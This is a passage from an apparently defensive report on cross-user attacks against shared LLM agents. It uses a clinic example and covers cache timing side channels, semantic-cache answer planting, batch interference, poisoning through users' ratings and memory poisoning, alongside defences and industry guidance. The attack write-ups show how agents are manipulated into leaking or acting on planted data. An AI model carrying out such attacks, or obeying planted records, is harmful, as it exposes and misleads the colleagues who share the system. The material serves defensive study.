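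Suppose the clinic drafts referral letters to the cancer unit with a prompt that puts the patient's name above several hundred words of standard text. The receptionist could send that prompt with a particular patient's name, and a fast reply would suggest that a colleague had just referred that patient. With any other name, the prompt would stop matching the colleague's near the start, and the reply would be slower.

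The match has to include everything the software places before the message, which helps the doctor. If the doctor's private memories come first, the receptionist would have to guess those as well.

#### Whose requests share a cache?

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent a long prompt of random letters from one account, then timed the response to a prompt with the same beginning from another. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared at least one cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven because it shared the cache for an embedding model. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes.

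Providers now usually keep each customer's prompt cache separate. OpenAI states that it doesn't share caches between organisations, and Microsoft states the same for Azure subscriptions. Neither statement covers sharing between two people in one organisation, such as the doctor and the receptionist. If a software company serves fifty clinics through a single account with the model provider, the provider may treat them all as one customer.

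Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, found this happening at OpenRouter, a service that passes its users' requests on to many model providers. In late 2025, Fahey tested three of those providers with separate accounts for the attacker and the victim:

| Provider | Direct access | Through OpenRouter's own account | Through OpenRouter with each user's own provider account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Cached text in 100% of tests | No sharing found |
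| Fireworks | No sharing found | Clear difference in timing | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cached text in 4.8% of tests | No sharing found |

The providers kept each account's cache separate, but OpenRouter's users shared a cache because OpenRouter sent their requests through a shared login. With Groq and OpenAI, the attacker didn't need to time the replies, because each reply includes the number of tokens that came from the cache. Fahey sent both the attacker's and the victim's prompts and did not recover any real user's text.

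#### How much can an attacker learn?

Reconstructing a stranger's prompt is much harder than confirming a guess. Gu and colleagues looked for a way to do it one token at a time but could not make it practical. One wrong token ends the match. Each guess also enters the cache, so a repeated guess may be fast only because the attacker sent it before. They thought it would be easier to recover a few private blanks in a known form. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) cites an earlier attack, InputSnatch, that recovered 62% of inputs exactly in a medical test.

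Abu Bakar's experiments suggest that a busy server makes timing a less reliable way to tell whether a prompt is cached. On a live server with real users, the cached prompt was faster than the uncached one in 79% of pairs. With two simulated users adding constant traffic, the share fell to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

That protection has limits, because an attacker can measure other requests instead of the reply to the guess. Sun and Xiao (2026) noticed in *Where the Savings Go* that when the server skips work on one request, every request waiting behind it moves forward. Their attacker surrounds the guess with a burst of tiny requests and counts how many processing steps those take to finish. Counting steps is much less sensitive to delays than measuring seconds.

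They scored the attack by its advantage:

Pr(attacker answers "cached" | cached) − Pr(attacker answers "cached" | not cached)

An advantage of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When one vLLM server handled replayed production traffic at up to half capacity, a single guess had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. When the traffic was spread over two or four servers, the advantage was still between 0.66 and 1.00 for texts of at least 4,096 tokens.

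The attack needs a brief period when nobody else's request arrives. For a text of 1,024 tokens at half capacity, the attacker must send 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. Sun and Xiao used their own servers and assumed the attacker already knew the candidate text. A curious receptionist is unlikely to try this, but somebody with programming access to the same cache could.

Gu and colleagues had suggested delaying cached replies so that they look uncached. This doesn't stop Sun and Xiao's attack, because requests waiting behind the guess still finish early. More generally, Sun and Xiao prove that if a provider allows leakage of at most ε, a user can gain at most on the order of kε from text written by k other accounts. With no leakage, users get none of the speedup, and all the savings go to the provider. They recommend giving each group of people who trust one another its own secret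 value in the hash, so that other groups' text never matches.

The longer text stays in the cache, the more time an attacker inside the same organisation has to guess it. OpenAI currently keeps entries for at least 30 minutes by default and lets developers ask for at least 12 hours.

### Caches that match by meaning

With a prompt cache, the model still writes a new reply. A semantic cache skips the model and returns a reply it wrote earlier. It stores each question k with its answer and returns that answer for a new question q if

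cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ

Here E turns a question into an embedding, the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are (1 is the maximum), and τ is a threshold that the operator sets.

This can fail without an attacker. Suppose the nurse asks "What's on my schedule today?" and the doctor then asks exactly the same question. The similarity is 1, so no threshold can separate the questions. If the cache ignores who is asking, the doctor gets the nurse's schedule, which is both a wrong answer and a disclosure.

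*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured ordinary mismatches by replaying prompts from three public benchmarks with a similarity threshold of 0.90. A match was valid if the benchmark treated the two prompts as equivalent. Only 15.8% of matches were valid for chatbot prompts, 14.2% for searches and 53.3% for classification tasks. A careful operator would probably choose a stricter threshold for such data, but the similarity scores of valid and invalid matches overlap, so any threshold that removes all the invalid matches also removes some valid ones.

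#### Planting an answer for somebody else

An attacker can deliberately create a false match. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a computer-generated string to a malicious message so that its embedding was close to that of a harmless question the victim might ask. The system answered the malicious message and cached the reply. When the victim asked the harmless question, the cache returned that reply.

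The attacker could only send messages and read replies, and tuned the string on a publicly available embedding model. The more successful of two versions worked on an average of 86.9% of victims' questions with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. The planted entry matched 80.6% of questions on AWS Bedrock and 88.3% on Azure. In a demonstration with a financial agent, a user asked about market news and received a cached response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares, which the agent carried out.

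This resembles poisoning a pooled memory bank, except that a semantic cache sends the old reply directly to the user or to the software that runs the tools, so the model cannot ignore the bad record.

The results do not show that AWS or Microsoft mix up their customers' answers. For AWS, the paper cites a guide to building a semantic cache, so the customer who builds the cache decides whose questions go in it. The clinic's software company could easily have added such a cache to save money without thinking of it as shared memory.

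Zhang, Yao and colleagues built a defence that deletes parts of the stored question. If a deletion makes the stored question more similar to the new one, and the deleted part seems to have shaped the answer, the cache rejects the match. This cut the success rates of three kinds of attack from 30.0% to 0.6%, from 80.2% to 2.6%, and from 91.6% to 1.4%. It also rejected about 5% of valid matches.

The defence is much less effective against ordinary mismatches. On the chatbot prompts, 84.2% of matches were invalid and it rejected only 30.6% of all matches, so at least 53 of every 100 matches were invalid but still accepted. A separate cache for each user would stop both problems between users, but the system would have to answer many repeated questions from scratch.

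### Other requests in the same batch

Servers also combine requests from several users into a batch and run them through the model together. For most model designs, each request's calculation is separate in principle. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains why this can fail for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In one design, each expert takes exactly K tokens from the batch:

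K = γBL / N

B is the number of requests, L is the number of tokens in each request, N is the number of experts, and γ is the average number of experts per token. One user's tokens compete with everyone else's for places at the experts.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) demonstrated an attack that exploits such competition. The victim asked the model Mixtral-8×7B to solve 1 + 1, in a batch of eight requests with 12 tokens each. The attacker controlled the other requests and repeatedly changed their text. By the 60th round of changes, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, which then dropped one of the victim's tokens. After 1,000 rounds, the model's most likely answer was 1 instead of 2.

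The attack required weakening Mixtral by adding a limit of 38 tokens per expert. The standard version has no such limit, so it is not vulnerable. The attacker also had to control nearly all of the batch, repeatedly. An ordinary user can't choose whose requests share a batch, though sending many requests would improve the odds.

Small accidental changes are more common. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) sent one fixed prompt in five different batches. A standard model gave two different replies and a mixture-of-experts model gave four. Repeating the test gave different counts, but the mixture-of-experts models still varied at least as much as the standard ones. The standard models probably vary because changing the batch can change the order in which a computer adds the same numbers, which affects rounding.

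Even this counts as a cross-user effect, but it is random, and nobody has shown an ordinary user steering it on a commercial service. It matters mostly because it adds to the variation that the comparison test has to allow for.

### Training on users' ratings

Many chatbots let people mark a reply as good or bad. If the provider trains on these ratings, one person's votes can change the model that everyone uses, and no separation of memories will prevent it. Hilel and colleagues studied this in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025). The attack works as follows:

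1. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model give sometimes one reply and sometimes another. One of the two contains what the attacker wants to spread.
2. The attacker marks that reply as good whenever it appears, and the other as bad.
3. The provider trains the model on the ratings.
4. The new model produces the attacker's content more often, even for people who never used the attacker's prompt.

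The attacker can only reward something the model already says, but in the experiments, what the model learned from contrived prompts carried over to normal conversations. A few hundred rated examples had a measurable effect, which persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary ratings.

The attacker needs only an account and a rating button, which blurs NIST's distinction between query access and control of training data. The attack doesn't expose other users' text, but it may change the answers everyone gets.

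It is much less clear that the attack would work on a major chatbot. A company with hundreds of millions of users collects far more ratings than a laboratory experiment does, and it can discard suspicious ratings or limit how much each account's ratings count. The study shows that the training method is vulnerable, but it didn't change a commercial model.

A small operator might be easier to attack. If the clinic's software company trained its own model on ratings from a few dozen staff, one person's several hundred votes could make up much of the total. With a big provider, the clinic would mainly be affected by other people's ratings. OpenAI's default for business customers would probably keep the receptionist's ratings out of training, but the clinic may still use a model trained on the public's ratings.

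The clinic also can't run the comparison test for this route, because the test requires two versions of the model, one trained with the attacker's ratings and one without. Only the company that trains the model can produce them.

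## Separating users, controlling sharing and recording who wrote what

A clinic can't control how its model provider trains on ratings, but it can decide how its own assistant stores and shares records. It can choose from three main kinds of protection. Separation gives each user their own memory, process (a running copy of the agent) and credentials. Permissioned sharing keeps a common store but sets rules on who may read and write each item. Provenance records who or what each stored item came from, and software can use it to stop untrusted items from prompting sensitive actions.

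They remove different parts of the five conditions for harming another user:

| Protection | Condition it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory | Coming back for someone else | The agent saves false text from a document |
| Own process | Coming back through shared files or transcripts | Users still share servers and a model |
| Own credentials | Consequences beyond the asker's own permissions | The agent misuses those permissions |
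| Permissioned sharing | Reaching the store, for people who may not write; coming back, for people who may not read | Harm between people who share access |
| Provenance | Having consequences, if the consequence is a sensitive action | Wrong answers |

None of these controls removes the other condition for harm, that the harmful record is still in memory when someone makes a request. Lin and colleagues list five requirements for governing memory, two of which address this gap. Operators should be able to restore an earlier state of the memory and to verify that deleted information is gone.

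### Separate memories

Separation only works if the software knows whose memory to open. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, describe a design in which one user has several agents. One agent learns the user's lasting preferences, another keeps track of current tasks, and a third answers questions. A central layer of software, the kernel, handles memory for all of them. For each request, the kernel:

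1. works out which user the request belongs to;
2. waits up to five seconds for any unfinished writes to that user's memory;
3. searches that user's memories;
4. drops any that a different agent marked as private;
5. puts up to ten of the most relevant ones in the prompt.

The agent that answers never searches the memory itself, so it can't skip the filter. If a record's sharing setting is missing or unreadable, the kernel treats the record as private. In the bug described earlier, by contrast, a memory without an owner's ID belonged to the whole system.

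In 450 trials with every memory marked private, no agent received another agent's memories. But the trials included no attacks, and they tested separation between agents of the same user, not between users.

Step 1 is the weak point for separating users. The kernel first looks for a user ID attached to the request. If there is none, it tries the most recent session, then a list of known users, and finally the agent's own ID. During development, Lum and Zhang found that substituting the agent's ID for the user's caused users to be mixed up when several trials ran at once. They also warn that a malicious agent might register itself as someone's latest session, causing the kernel to apply its rules to the wrong person's memory. A clinic could avoid this guessing by taking the ID only from the sign-in system and refusing requests without one.

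Even if each user has a private memory, one user can still affect another through shared files or a shared service account. Separate processes and credentials prevent this, as in OpenClaw's advice to run one gateway per trust boundary.

### Permissioned sharing

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared memory for organisations where people have different permissions that change over time. For each point in time, the system lists which agents each user may use and which resources, such as databases, each agent may open. It also permanently records when each stored item, or fragment, was created, who contributed it, which agents produced it and which resources they used.

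Let A(m) be the agents behind fragment m, and R(m) the resources. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may read:

M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

The user must have permission to use every agent that helped create the fragment, and the agent now serving the user must have permission to open every resource used to create it.

Suppose the clinic has a scheduling agent that reads the calendar and a results agent that reads the lab database. The doctor and the nurse may use both, but the receptionist may use only the scheduling agent. The doctor asks the results agent about a patient, and the system saves a fragment to the shared memory, where it is available for the nurse's requests but not the receptionist's. The system checks current permissions at every read, so if the clinic withdraws the nurse's access to the results agent, the fragment stops appearing for the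 nurse from the next request without anyone having to find or relabel it.

#### Secrecy without protection from false records

This rule keeps secrets well but does little to protect the doctor from poisoning. The receptionist's fragments come from the scheduling agent, which the doctor may also use, so the doctor can receive all of them. The people with the most access can receive fragments from everybody. Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from the 1970s, forbids this kind of flow from less trusted sources to more trusted users. To prevent it, the clinic would need another rule based on who contributed each fragment. The system already stores the contributor's name, but the read rule doesn't use it.

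The rules for writing are also weaker than those for reading. GPT-4o rewrites each exchange for the user's private memory and again for the shared one, with instructions to remove personal details from the shared version, much like the write-time sanitiser discussed earlier. If GPT-4o leaves a patient's name in a shared fragment, the read rule will let anyone with the right permissions see it. Rezazadeh and colleagues describe adherence to the access policies as "provable", but acknowledge that the system's language models may occasionally breach them. *AIM* (2026) enforces access in the search index but similarly depends on automatic classification to decide what is private.

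An organisation can instead limit who writes. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes workspaces with three roles. Owners control everything, stewards can edit, and viewers can ask questions and add their own data but can't change the shared version. This removes the first condition for viewers, but it also prevents colleagues from learning from the viewers' work.

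#### What the tests covered

Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three tests:

- **Everyone shares everything.** Five users asked 2,556 questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped between users, shared memory cut calls to the article databases by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Accuracy stayed above 90%.
- **Different permissions.** Four business roles had access to different agents. Sharing again reduced calls, but the questions had no correct answers to check against.
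- **Changing permissions.** The researchers gradually gave five users access to five science agents and then took it away. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and databases they had permission for.

The last test shows that the system followed its access lists as they changed. It doesn't show whether a fragment ever revealed information from a database the reader couldn't open, and none of the tests included an attacker.

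A fragment's lists could also become incomplete as agents build on earlier fragments. R(m) covers the resources an agent used while creating the fragment. Suppose the results agent answers the doctor's next question from memory, without opening the lab database. On a literal reading of the definition, the new fragment lists no database, so the scheduling agent may read it when serving the doctor. If the scheduling agent then saves a follow-up plan that mentions the diagnosis, the plan lists only the scheduling agent, and the receptionist can read it. To prevent this, the system would have to apply each fragment's restrictions to everything derived from it.

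### Provenance that survives summarising

*MAP-Graph* (2026) points out that a relevance score based only on a record's text can't show whether the record was derived from something private, untrusted or since revoked. The system has to store the links between a record and its sources separately.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, built a defence that does this. Suppose the doctor's assistant summarises a supplier's brochure containing a false claim that the supplier has a new bank account. A month later, the doctor asks the assistant to pay the supplier's bill. MemLineage works as follows:

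1. When the assistant saves the summary, the software records its writer and its parents, which are the items in the context window at the time.
2. It gives each parent p a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new record c.
3. It gives the record a trust level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted items, 2 for derived from untrusted items, and 3 for external. The brochure is at level 3.
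4. It signs the record, including the trust level, and adds it to a log that only grows. Anyone who changes the level later invalidates the signature.
5. When the assistant retrieves the summary, the software checks the signature and attaches the level.
6. Before a payment or other sensitive action, a separate program checks where the important values came from. It can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace an untrusted value with one from a trusted source.

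The new record takes the least trusted level among its influential parents:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Here w is the weight and τ is a threshold that the operator sets. The summary is therefore also at level 3, and so is a summary of that summary. Ouyang and Hou prove that the untrusted status persists through any number of steps as long as every link's weight exceeds τ. A signature alone would not help, for the same reason that signing didn't stop legitimate users in Sharma's design.

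#### Results

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| Three scripted attacks | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Supplier document recalled in a later session, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Six banking task pairs | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| The same, with an agent set to trust tool outputs | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Signatures alone stopped one of the three scripted attacks. Those attacks didn't use a live model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but give little evidence of how often it would fail in practice. The live samples are small, and zero successes in 20 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

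Checking individual values makes the defence less disruptive. In a scripted test of 13 legitimate actions with some untrusted text in the context, none were completed under a rule that blocked every sensitive action in such a context. With MemLineage's value checks, nine were completed and all 13 of the attacker's values were blocked. But the program needs a trusted source to replace a bad value. In the banking tests, the benchmark supplied the correct bill details, whereas a clinic would need something like an authenticated connection to its billing system.

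Signing and storing a record added only about 0.2 milliseconds of computing time, but using a second model to estimate the weights would add a model call to every write.

#### When the links are wrong

The software can give every item in the context window a weight of 1. This never loses a link to a known parent, but it may mark a harmless record as untrusted just because a brochure was also in the window. A second model can estimate the weights more selectively, but the defence then depends on its estimates.

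Ouyang and Hou simulated a model whose estimate of a parent record's influence started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each step, reaching about 0.22 (0.9 × 0.7⁴) by the fifth. Because this was below the threshold τ of 0.3, the software ignored the link, found no other influential parent, and treated the record as trusted. An attacker could exploit this default by getting the agent to save a record without listing its parents, or by making an untrusted parent appear less influential. Stricter settings stopped both attacks, but refusing sensitive actions based on records without parents also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which a user had saved an instruction to send an email.

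#### A colleague as an untrusted source

MemLineage treats users' messages as trusted in its threat model, so it would probably not stop the receptionist from using MINJA on a pooled memory, though Ouyang and Hou didn't run MINJA. To protect colleagues from one another, the clinic would have to make a record's trust level depend on whom the agent is serving. The receptionist's records could count as trusted when the agent serves the receptionist and as external when it serves the doctor. This seems feasible because MemLineage already records the writer, but its tests don't cover it.

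Even then, the doctor could get the wrong count of last year's visits, because MemLineage deliberately lets agents use untrusted records for ordinary answers and intervenes only before sensitive actions. The clinic could show the source next to the answer, but that would help only if the doctor noticed it.

Provenance also helps with repairs after an attack. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which an agent built new skills from earlier ones. Removing only the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all of it. An administrator can find what was derived from a harmful skill only if the system has recorded which earlier skills each new one was built from.

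### Enforcing a boundary instead of asking for it

Labeling a record as someone else's, or instructing the model not to use it, works only if the model complies. A check outside the model keeps the record out of the context window, or blocks an unauthorized action, regardless of what the model outputs.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its system, ShareMem, divides memory into reusable experience and personal preferences. Users share the experience, which covers how to do a task and which preferences to look up, while each user's preferences stay in that user's own store. If the clinic used ShareMem, a shared record might explain how to count visits and mention that people define "last year" differently. The doctor's own memory would then supply the doctor's definition.

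The agent may search for preferences while it works. It writes the query, but the software determines which user's store the query searches, so no query can return a colleague's preferences.

For comparison, the researchers built a version that also retrieved other users' preferences. It labelled each one with its source and told the model that the current user's preferences took priority. They then examined failed tasks in which the agent had seen other people's preferences:

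| Tasks | Failures examined | Failures caused by using someone else's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Personal services such as delivery and travel | 6,809 | 235 (3.5%) |
| Coding to a user's rules | 4,904 | 166 (3.4%) |

On the coding tasks, the share ranged from 0.3% for DeepSeek v4-flash to 10.7% for Gemma 4-26B. These are shares of failures, so the rate across all tasks would be lower. A language model judged each case three times, and a case counted only if all three judgements agreed. The agents mostly respected the labels, but an operator couldn't predict which requests would be exceptions.

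Checks outside the model also fail, as the missing search filters described earlier show. But a missing filter usually causes the same failure each time, so a developer can reproduce it and write a test for it. A model may enforce a boundary in a hundred tests and then fail to enforce it when someone words the request differently.

Software can only enforce rules that someone can state precisely. The model, or a person who approves its answer, still has to decide how much of the nurse's calendar to repeat to the doctor.

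### What separation costs

With private memories, each person's agent has to find information that a colleague's agent has already stored. The 61% reduction in database calls roughly indicates how much work is repeated, though it was measured among users who asked many of the same questions.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect on quality. They gave four models private memories and then added shared experience, without sharing preferences:

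| Benchmark | Task | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 2.4 to 4.1 |
| VitaBench 2.0 | Personal services | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| MemoryCode | Coding to a user's rules | 0.2 to 2.9 |

These gains are modest, and they shrink as the user's own memory covers more of their tasks. On Mind2Web, sharing added 4.1 points for one model when users had no experience of the websites in their tasks. It added 1.3 points when their memories covered about half of the tasks, and nothing when they covered nearly all. A new nurse would therefore lose more from separation than a doctor who has used the assistant for a year.

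The gains also depend on the quality of the shared records. The Mind2Web experience came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with the agent's own attempts, including unsuccessful ones, the gain from sharing fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. A clinic's memory would consist largely of the agent's own work, so the clinic might benefit less than the table suggests unless it filtered out bad attempts.

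Sharing preferences as well mostly didn't help, and gave lower average scores than ShareMem for all four models on both benchmarks that included preferences. The clinic would probably lose little by keeping preferences private, and doing so would also reduce contamination from one person's definition of "last year". It wouldn't stop a deliberate attack on the shared experience, because MINJA's false claim that patient A's data has moved to patient B's file looks like a useful fact about the database. Hu and colleagues didn't test any attacks. *Who Remembers What?* warns that low leakage in its own tests doesn't justify deploying shared memory without access control and a privacy review. It adds that users should have to consent to sharing and should be able to inspect and delete what the system learned from them.

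Separation hurts performance far more if it cuts a user's own agents off from one another. In Lum and Zhang's tests, GPT-4o scored 1.05 out of 5 for using the user's profile when each agent's memories were private, and 4.69 when the agents shared them. Sharing raised scores by 2.4 to 4.0 points across three models and three measures. The gains were large partly because the test questions were deliberately vague, such as asking what to focus on next, so an agent without the user's information had almost no basis for an answer. These results support sharing among the doctor's agents, but they aren't evidence for or against sharing between the doctor and the nurse.

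An operator could go further and stop the agent from recalling any memories. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, this blocked all three attacks but also prevented all four harmless tasks. *GateMem* found a milder conflict in 91 simulated group conversations, with consistent trade-offs among usefulness, access control and deletion.

### Stolen and disguised accounts

Separating users can still help, although it is incomplete because, as Dong and colleagues point out, an attacker could hijack a user's account. They recommend memory isolation along with strong user authentication.

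Separating users' memories makes the attack harder and reduces how many people it reaches. If a clinic's 30 staff share a pooled memory, a receptionist can use their own account to try to mislead all 29 colleagues. With private memories, the receptionist needs the login of each colleague they want to reach.

Suppose also, with invented figures, that a fake sign-in page fools 10% of the people who receive it and that 20% report it. If the receptionist sends it only to the doctor, the doctor has a 10% chance of falling for it and a 20% chance of reporting it. If the receptionist sends it to all 29 colleagues, they can expect about three logins, but the chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − 0.8²⁹, or more than 99%. This assumes people react independently, which is optimistic for a small office where everyone might fall for the same message. Even so, separation protects the staff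 as a whole much better than it protects one carefully chosen victim.

Someone who steals the doctor's login may not need to poison the agent's memory, because they can already read patients' records and send messages in the doctor's name. But any false records they add will stay in memory after the doctor changes the password, so the clinic should review everything the agent saved while the thief had access. The false records will also carry the doctor's name, so names won't identify them, but creation times can narrow the search.

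Impersonating a user can be much easier than stealing their account, as the copied display name in *Agents of Chaos* showed. If the clinic's software chose a memory by display name, the receptionist could copy the doctor's name and reach the doctor's private memory in about a minute. Dong and colleagues' objection is strongest for systems like this, and using a permanent ID from the sign-in system instead answers much of it.

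### Many accounts and rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. An attacker can weaken it by using extra accounts, as with a cap on stored records. With a limit of 15 messages a day, a 75-message MINJA attack would take five days from one account, but an attacker with five accounts could finish it in a day.

Accounts that share a memory could also split the steps of the attack between them, with one sending the long version of a question and another sending the shortened versions. A monitor that checks each account separately might then miss that the messages are getting shorter.

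The limit gives more protection when it is harder to get another account. The clinic creates one account for each employee, so a receptionist would probably need help from colleagues or an administrator to use five. A public customer-service agent may let anyone with an email address open an account.

Private memories don't have this weakness. An attacker with five accounts can poison five private memories, but the agent reads none of them when it serves the doctor. Permissioned sharing can also resist extra accounts if new accounts can read the shared store but not write to it, because the attacker then has to get write permission for each one.

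Provenance alone can make the problem worse. If five accounts store the same false claim, the records appear to come from five independent people, and software that looks for agreement may count them as confirmation. The clinic could instead limit how many new records about one patient enter the shared memory each day across all accounts. This would catch the five accounts, but it would also delay legitimate records for a very sick patient whom many staff are treating.

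## How to write a threat model for a multi-user agent

Five accounts help an attacker only if the clinic pools its memory. Much of the access that attacks need is likewise useful only in some products. Security reports often label an attack "requires backend access" or "requires only an account". These labels combine what the attack has to do with who can do it in a particular product, though the reports present them as properties of the attack alone.

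Let C be the set of abilities an attack needs, and D(v) the set that a deployment gives to person v. Then v can carry out the attack if

C ⊆ D(v)

Researchers can work out C in a laboratory. Only the operator knows D(v), and it changes whenever the operator changes what users share.

MINJA, the attack on pooled memory, works only if the attacker can get the agent to save a misleading record and the victim's requests search the store that holds it. With the clinic's pooled memory, the receptionist can meet both conditions. With private memories, the receptionist would have to steal the doctor's login to meet the second. The claim that the attack "requires only an account" is therefore true only for the pooled deployment.

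Lin and colleagues describe MemMorph, an attack that makes an agent choose the wrong tool. They tested it both with direct access to the memory's backend and through ordinary dialogue. Anyone who had classified it under "backend access" based on the first test alone would have had to reclassify it after seeing the second.

A user account gives less power than backend access, so it is better to split "backend access" into specific abilities (add, alter, delete, set the source label) and check whether an account grants each one. AgentPoison would still fail at most clinics because the doctor has no reason to type its trigger phrase.

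Whether a finding counts as a vulnerability can depend on the deployment. OpenClaw supports only one trust boundary per gateway, so it closes reports that assume hostile users on one shared host without acting on them. This is fair, since its trust model is published. But a software company that put fifty clinics on one gateway anyway could not rely on OpenClaw's bug reports to learn about such attacks.

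### Does this make every product a special case?

If access depends on the deployment, so does the severity of an attack. A clinic with no security staff can't look up the severity in a catalogue, a vendor can't publish one threat model for all its customers, and every change of settings might make last month's analysis wrong. Shared labels are meant to save people from analyzing each deployment. I think this is the best argument for keeping them, and it would be decisive if products differed in hundreds of relevant ways.

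They seem to differ in only a few. Four questions find nearly all the routes between users described so far:

| Question | Examples it finds |
|---|---|
| Who can cause something to be stored, and whose requests bring it back? | False records, rules set in a group channel, the wrong count of last year's visits, poisoned documents, planted answers in a cache |
| Whose credentials does the agent use? | Requests to somebody else's OpenClaw agent, the ServiceNow tickets, logins kept in memory |
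| What can one user learn or use up through shared machinery? | Timing a prompt cache, exhausting a quota |
| Does anything users do change the model? | Training on ratings |

A clinic manager can answer most of these questions from the product's documentation or by asking the vendor. The answers stay valid until somebody changes the relevant setting.

The objection is right about likelihood, though. The questions show that a message from the receptionist can reach the doctor's context window, but not how often the model will follow it. That rate varies with the model, the wording of the message and the other records in memory, so the clinic has to test it.

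### What current guidance asks

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. The sixth entry, ASI06, is memory and context poisoning. OWASP's longer guide, *Agentic AI* (2025), describes 17 threats and how to reduce them. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also has advice on agent memory.

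They differ in whether one user can be the attacker and another the victim:

| Guidance | Where users can attack one another | Where the attacker is someone else, or unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, threat guide | Shared memory | The decision path, which doesn't ask who shares the memory |
| OWASP, summary of the Top 10 | Only by implication, through credentials an agent inherits | Memory poisoning "across sessions or agents" |
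| MITRE ATLAS | Shared conversations | Memory, which it describes as belonging to one user |
| NIST's 2025 classification | Only by implication, as someone with query access | Prompt injection by the primary user or an outsider |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not among its attack vectors | Users who attack the system, and outsiders who attack users |
| AWS | Memory, which it advises splitting by user or group | The source of the harm, which it calls an "affected session" |

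#### OWASP

OWASP's threat guide is the most explicit about memory. It warns of attackers "exploiting shared memory allowing users to affect other users", and gives the example of false refund policies in a customer service system's shared memory. It also covers the confused deputy problem.

A reader who follows the guide's decision path could miss the difference between the clinic's deployments. The second of its six questions is whether the agent relies on stored memory. The answer is yes for both the doctor's laptop and the pooled bank, so they get the same list of threats. Adding "and who else can write to it?" to that question would distinguish them.

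*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on NIST's website, summarises the Top 10. Sotiropoulos co-leads the OWASP project, so the slides give OWASP's view and are not NIST guidance. Their example for ASI06 is an attacker who corrupts one Gemini user's long-term memory. *OWASP ASI06*, an explainer by the vendor Vectorize, reads the entry as also covering shared context, so the slides may understate its scope.

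OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post by one of ASI06's co-leads, again describes an attack with a single victim. A developer copies a software project, approves the installation of a package, and ends up with harmful instructions in Claude Code's memory. The post argues that memory deserves the same scrutiny as credentials. That seems right for shared memory too, where a record can affect people who never approved anything.

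#### MITRE and NIST

MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* divides the problem into memory and threads. *Thread* covers the clinic's fourth deployment almost exactly. It describes an agent in a Slack channel, where one person's malicious message can change how the agent treats everyone else. *Memory*, however, refers to a "user-specific database", which is a different design from the clinic's pooled memory.

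Another technique in the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) applies to the charts and shared documents. It covers false or malicious content in databases and document stores that an agent's tools read. MITRE rates it "Feasible", while it rates some other techniques "Demonstrated" or "Realized". AppOmni's attack through ServiceNow tickets looks like a demonstration of this technique, so a clinic shouldn't assume from the rating that the attack is only theoretical.

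NIST's 2025 classification is useful for describing what an attacker can do. Its term "query access", for example, fits the receptionist's capabilities well. The classification is less useful for saying who the victim is, because neither of its kinds of prompt injection fits a colleague who misuses a shared agent.

#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's brief assigns responsibilities to developers, deployers, tool providers, outside services and users. Users choose what an agent may do and can be harmed if it goes wrong. They can also be attackers, but the brief describes direct prompt injection as a user overriding the system's instructions, not as one user harming another.

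The brief recommends considering a rule against giving one agent all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The rule is aimed at outsiders who want to steal data, and it would stop many of them. But it wouldn't stop an attacker who is already inside the clinic and can read the group agent's replies. Even if the agent couldn't send anything outside the clinic, it could still show the receptionist a test result or give the doctor a false answer.

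The brief's advice on least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) is more useful here. Following it, the clinic would question why one service account can open every record, although the agent would still need the doctor's access for some requests.

#### Harm without an attacker

Most of this guidance is about adversaries, but a threat model that begins with the question "who would want to do this?" will leave out cases like the nurse's harmless definition of "last year". The Forum does discuss accidents, but its example is an agent that misunderstands the person it is working for. Promptfoo's *Benign Cross-User Contamination* lists accidental effects of one user on another as a vulnerability in their own right.

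### A procedure

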